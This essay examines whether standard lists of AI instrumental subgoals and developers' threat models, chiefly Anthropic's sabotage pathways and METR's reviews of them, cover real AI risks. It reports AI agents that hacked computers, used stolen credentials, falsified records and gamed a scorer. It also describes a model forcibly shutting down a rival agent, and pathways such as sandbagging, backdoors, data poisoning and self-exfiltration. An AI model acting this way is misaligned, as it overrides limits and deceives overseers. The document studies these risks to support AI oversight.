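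OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had. The theory behind the list of convergent instrumental subgoals concerns an agent's best plan. The agents' plan was far from the best for their apparent goal, but it still included a lot of the conduct on the list. They took over computers, used other people's credentials and researched ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

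The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 | Nearest entry on the standard list |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | self-improvement, if it includes gathering information |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 | self-improvement, on the same condition |
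| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | resource acquisition |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 | self-improvement, loosely |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 | none |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 | none, since this served the task directly |
| Helping other agents | 21 | none, unless the agents shared a goal |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. They think the model may have described the agents too charitably. The agents' written reasoning still provides evidence about their motives that an outside observer of the attack would not have had.

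Self-preservation was a weak motive for some agents. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their chance of passing, to get information for the others. One agent, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero, gave up a large remaining budget after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. Others shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and described the sharing as altruistic.

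An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had received some training in collaboration, so a habit of helping may explain why an agent would end its own run. Another possible explanation is that the agents shared the goal of finding a general method of fooling the scorer. The others could then pursue that goal after one agent stopped, just as a program's remaining copies can carry on when one is lost. But each agent was trying to pass its own task, and an agent that had stopped running couldn't benefit from the method. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

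### Whether learning about the scorer belongs on the list

Under Arbital's paperclip test, learning how a scorer works is a convergent strategy if people will use the score to decide what happens to the AI. An AI that wanted paperclips would then have reason to learn what its evaluators reward, because a bad result could lead them to retrain it or take it out of service. An AI that nobody evaluates would have no such reason, so learning about one's evaluators is conditionally convergent, as deception is.

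Bostrom's category of cognitive enhancement includes getting better information, so the list arguably already covers an AI breaking into another company to find out how its test will be marked. But few people would think of that when they read "self-improvement". The list would be a better warning if it had a separate entry for learning how overseers judge and monitor an AI. That entry would fit with Arbital's entries for the period when humans can still stop an AI.

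When they cheated the scorer, the agents behaved like the version of Omohundro's chess robot that only wants a high number in its register. If they ultimately wanted a passing score, tampering with the scorer would achieve that goal directly. The listed subgoals would explain why the agents wanted credentials and information, but not why they wanted to pass without solving the task. They probably wanted that because of what their training rewarded.

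### What researchers can observe safely

None of these cases was a catastrophe. Most of the experiments used simulated settings with nothing serious at stake, and Hugging Face eventually locked out the remaining agents. But one of the investigators, giving a personal view in the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Among the exceptions, one agent refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. The investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

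Evidence of this kind also favours the list for a reason unrelated to how the tests were designed. An AI that needs resources or secrecy usually has to take smaller steps first, such as stealing a password or falsifying a record, which people can observe and survive. An AI that already controls a country's missiles might go straight to launching them. No developer would test that with real missiles, and a record of past incidents could include it only after a catastrophe. Researchers could learn more by giving models simulated control of dangerous systems and watching whether they misuse power they hadn't sought.

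## What developers' lists of threats leave out

Developers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which dangerous plans they overlooked. When they decide whether to release a model or keep using it, they usually list some threats, judge how likely each one is, and draw a conclusion about the model's overall risk. That conclusion depends on what the list leaves out. If nine threats each carry at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, together they carry at most 0.9%, but that total doesn't limit the risk from a tenth threat that nobody listed.

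Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses four "particularly salient" kinds of catastrophic risk in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns sabotage by AI models. The company judges each risk to be low or very low, and concludes from this that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

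Sabotage is the category that overlaps most with the standard list of subgoals. Anthropic uses the word for cases where an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The definition includes inadvertent tampering, so it doesn't require a particular motive.

### How Anthropic chose its pathways

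Anthropic (2025) first divided sabotage into pathways in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, completed in October 2025. In the announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company said it avoided the term "safety case" because it was only describing the risk as it saw it, not arguing that the risk was below a preset level. It also declined to give a probability because it didn't think it understood the pathways well enough.

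Anthropic named nine pathways and called them "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give fairly high assurance about catastrophic risk overall. The pathways are intermediate events that could make a catastrophe more likely later, not catastrophes themselves. Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk it was assessing to pass through one of them, or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. A short list of pathways could therefore cover many catastrophes without naming each one.

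Anthropic looked mainly at its own use of Claude. It expected its models to get powerful access earliest there and to have large amounts of computing power within reach, and it thought convergent goals such as self-preservation would be most salient to a model there. So Anthropic used the theory of convergent subgoals to help decide where to look, but didn't derive its pathways from a list of those subgoals.

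The table compares the nine pathways with the standard list of subgoals. Anthropic supplied the ratings in the middle column, and the last column is a judgement about which subgoal each pathway most resembles.

| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Nearest entry on the standard list |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on safety research | many, simple | deception |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | few, complex | deception |
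| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | few, complex | goal preservation, if those models share its goals |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | a moderate number, moderately complex | goal preservation, on the same condition |
| Leaks that sabotage the developer | few, simple | none |
| Self-exfiltration (escaping to outside computers) and autonomous operation | few, complex | self-preservation and resource acquisition |
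| Persistent rogue internal deployment | a moderate number, complex | self-preservation and resource acquisition |
| Research sabotage within other AI developers | varied | deception |
| Decision sabotage within major governments | many, moderately complex | deception, and resource acquisition if it gains power |

Eight of the nine pathways resemble a listed subgoal, at least in how the AI behaves. No pathway corresponds to self-improvement, although Anthropic's separate category for automated research partly overlaps with it.

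Leaks are the only one of the nine pathways without a counterpart on the standard list of instrumental subgoals. Anthropic was thinking mostly of a model that exposes what it believes to be wrongdoing, and so acts from a moral motive. In simulated tests, Opus 4 did this only in extreme cases, such as when a company's leaders knowingly let thousands of people be poisoned to protect the share price. It leaked nothing in a small test with 11 scenarios about wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer, each run ten times. Anthropic still considered leaks the least well mitigated pathway and the most likely to lead to a significant incident.

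By the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped leaks from its list and kept the other eight pathways. This may be because it had already judged that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

### What Anthropic claims about plans it didn't list

Anthropic doesn't claim that its list of pathways is complete. In both reports, it writes that misaligned models could lead to catastrophe in many other ways, and that it doesn't believe anyone deeply understands the range of such risks. But it words what it does claim differently in each report.

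In the pilot, Anthropic made a claim about its evidence, which it said would also support the conclusion that any other severe sabotage pathway was largely mitigated. In February, it claimed that its pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". This is closer to a claim about coverage, but including similar pathways makes it hard to test. Anthropic could count a new pathway as covered if existing safeguards would stop it, and otherwise place it in the small remainder, which nobody can measure without knowing what is in it.

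The assessment's scope also excludes some dangerous plans before any threats are listed. Anthropic notes in the pilot that customers can connect Claude to any powerful systems they like, and may not tell the company or the model what those systems can do in the real world. The AI that shut down a country's power grid would probably be a customer's AI. It could also go straight from its ordinary job to the disaster, without passing through any of the nine intermediate events.

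### Why one-off actions are harder to rule out

Anthropic based much of its confidence in Opus 4 on three findings. The model often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, even when testers asked it to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, although it might still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

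A long plan exposes a model to all of these weaknesses. If a model has a 95% chance of getting through each step without a mistake that somebody notices, and the steps are independent, it has only about an 8% chance of completing a 50-step plan. Anthropic adds that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to modify the model heavily or remove it from important work. A plan that requires the same misbehaviour in many separate conversations also requires a consistent goal, which testers would have many chances to notice.

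A model needs neither skill nor consistency to take a single simple action. It might do so during a rare lapse, and the harm might be complete before anyone responds. Anthropic therefore wrote that its evidence was strongly reassuring about extended plans but less so about one-off actions. For actions that are both simple and rare, Anthropic relied more on arguments specific to each pathway.

In February, Anthropic argued that even a few acute acts of sabotage would require difficult steps before they could cause a catastrophe, and that most pathways would take at least a few days to become irreversible. Both claims are reasonable for a model doing office work at an AI company, but they depend on what the model controls, and neither would apply to an AI that could launch missiles with one command.

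### What METR questioned

METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed both sabotage assessments and had access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It separately assessed the inference from these low risks to a low overall risk, agreed with it, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it as sufficient.

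Most of their objections concerned evidence within the argument. They thought that Opus 4 might follow misaligned reasoning instinctively, without writing it down. They also thought it might recognise tests without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative. And they couldn't tell how Anthropic had judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage.

One minor objection was closer to a criticism of which threats Anthropic had chosen. METR thought Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might undermine safety research as it was carried out, and had paid too little attention to how it might steer researchers towards the wrong projects. The reviewers treated this as a gap within two existing pathways, so they didn't ask for a tenth pathway.

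Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly identical to the sabotage section of its February report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that low risk on every pathway, of which there were now eight, indicates low sabotage risk overall. It only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and government decisions, because Anthropic's case on those three relied on alignment tests that the model might have recognised as tests.

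This time the reviewers did identify a missing threat, that misalignment could spread among copies of Claude used outside Anthropic and then reach those inside. They objected that Anthropic had set this possibility aside, but rated the problem as minor and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised its text. They also asked Anthropic to state an assumption it had left out, that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale.

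So METR mainly questioned the reasoning within the pathways and accepted Anthropic's selection of them. Its agreement is some evidence for the selection, since the reviewers found plenty of other faults. But they were reviewing the pathways that Anthropic gave them, and finding a flaw in an argument is easier than noticing a threat that nobody has described. Their agreement also applied to particular models. METR several times discounted its worries about Opus 4 because the model's capabilities were limited.

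In its summary of the 2026 review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on a list of threats, because an unlisted kind of incident would have counted too. However, a few weeks without a major incident reveal little about rare acts, or about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

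### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, included a section on specific pathways. Anthropic reorganised the whole argument in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model it hadn't released. The category once called sabotage is now "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The report still describes eight pathways, but bases its case on eight general claims, one of which is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic had previously avoided arguing that its taxonomy was sufficient, so the adequacy of its threat modelling is now an explicit premise that others can dispute.

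Anthropic also sorts threats by whether people could reverse them, and by whether they arise from its own use of a model or somebody else's. As in a fault tree, every plan fits into one of these categories, so the company has to make some argument about irreversible acts and outside users. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from irreversible threats within the company if the misalignment was already known or appeared only in certain contexts. For the same kinds of misalignment in outside use, it considers prevention only "somewhat likely", although it thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to begin there.

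The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". According to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026), the reasons included how Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to provoke it. When several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. Preventing rivals is on Arbital's list but not on the standard one. Observing models broadly therefore found behaviour that a test built only from the standard list might have missed.

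A threat can also be missing from a report's chapters, the level above the pathways. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that offensive hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, though the post calls it the largest single cause of changes in the document. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, doesn't closely match any of the eight February pathways. Anthropic can still respond to a threat that has no chapter, but readers can't see how large the company thinks that threat is or whether it has grown.

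METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

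### Tracking capabilities instead of aims

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 3.0, from September 2025, included exploratory thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which concerned whether a model could understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged misalignment with the risks of AI research and tracks stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant facts about one's own circumstances).

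AIs with very different goals can need the same capabilities. Whether its goal is to calculate pi, make people suffer or be switched off, an AI needs stealth if people would stop it on discovering its plan. A developer who can show that a model lacks stealth has therefore ruled out every plan that requires it, including plans with motives that nobody has imagined.

This makes a safety argument less dependent on a complete list of plans, but it requires assuming that dangerous plans need the listed capabilities, and some don't. Someone who tracked only stealth and situational awareness could miss the grid AI, which already had the controls, and gradual disempowerment, which happens in plain view.

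The argument also works only while the model is unable to evade oversight. Once it can, the developer has to show that it won't, or that some safeguard would stop it. That may mean going back to particular plans and asking what would prevent each one.

Claude's recent history suggests that this stage may not last long. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so the tests no longer helped to establish the limits of the model's ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR noted that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's preliminary results also suggested that the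 previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring.

### Evidence that reaches unlisted plans

Neither company needs to list every plan if it has evidence that would also count against the unlisted ones. Which unlisted plans the evidence counts against depends on the type of evidence.

| Evidence | Unlisted plans that it makes less likely | Unlisted plans that it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
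| The model is unreliable on long, complex tasks | those with many difficult steps | a simple act using access it already has |
| The model can't hide what it is doing | those that people would notice and stop in time | sudden acts, and harm that people tolerate |
| Tests find no consistent dangerous goals | those that require the same goal in many conversations | rare lapses, and harm from pursuing an assigned goal |
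| The model can't reach dangerous systems | those that need such systems, whatever the motive | harm through access that people chose to give it |
| The model has been in wide use without a major incident | those that would cause frequent, visible harm | rare acts, and plans that depend on a future opportunity |

A simple, sudden act that uses access people have already granted falls outside nearly all of the standard subgoals. Anthropic partly accepts this, writing that pathways requiring less complex and less frequent misbehaviour need more specific discussion. But a developer can only discuss the specific pathways it has thought of, so the safety argument most needs a complete list for the plans that the standard subgoals are least likely to cover.

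For those plans, a developer could list the systems an AI controls instead of the plans it might make. The developer could complete this list more easily within its own company, where it can check what it has connected to its models. Outside the company, it would need its customers to say what they have connected.
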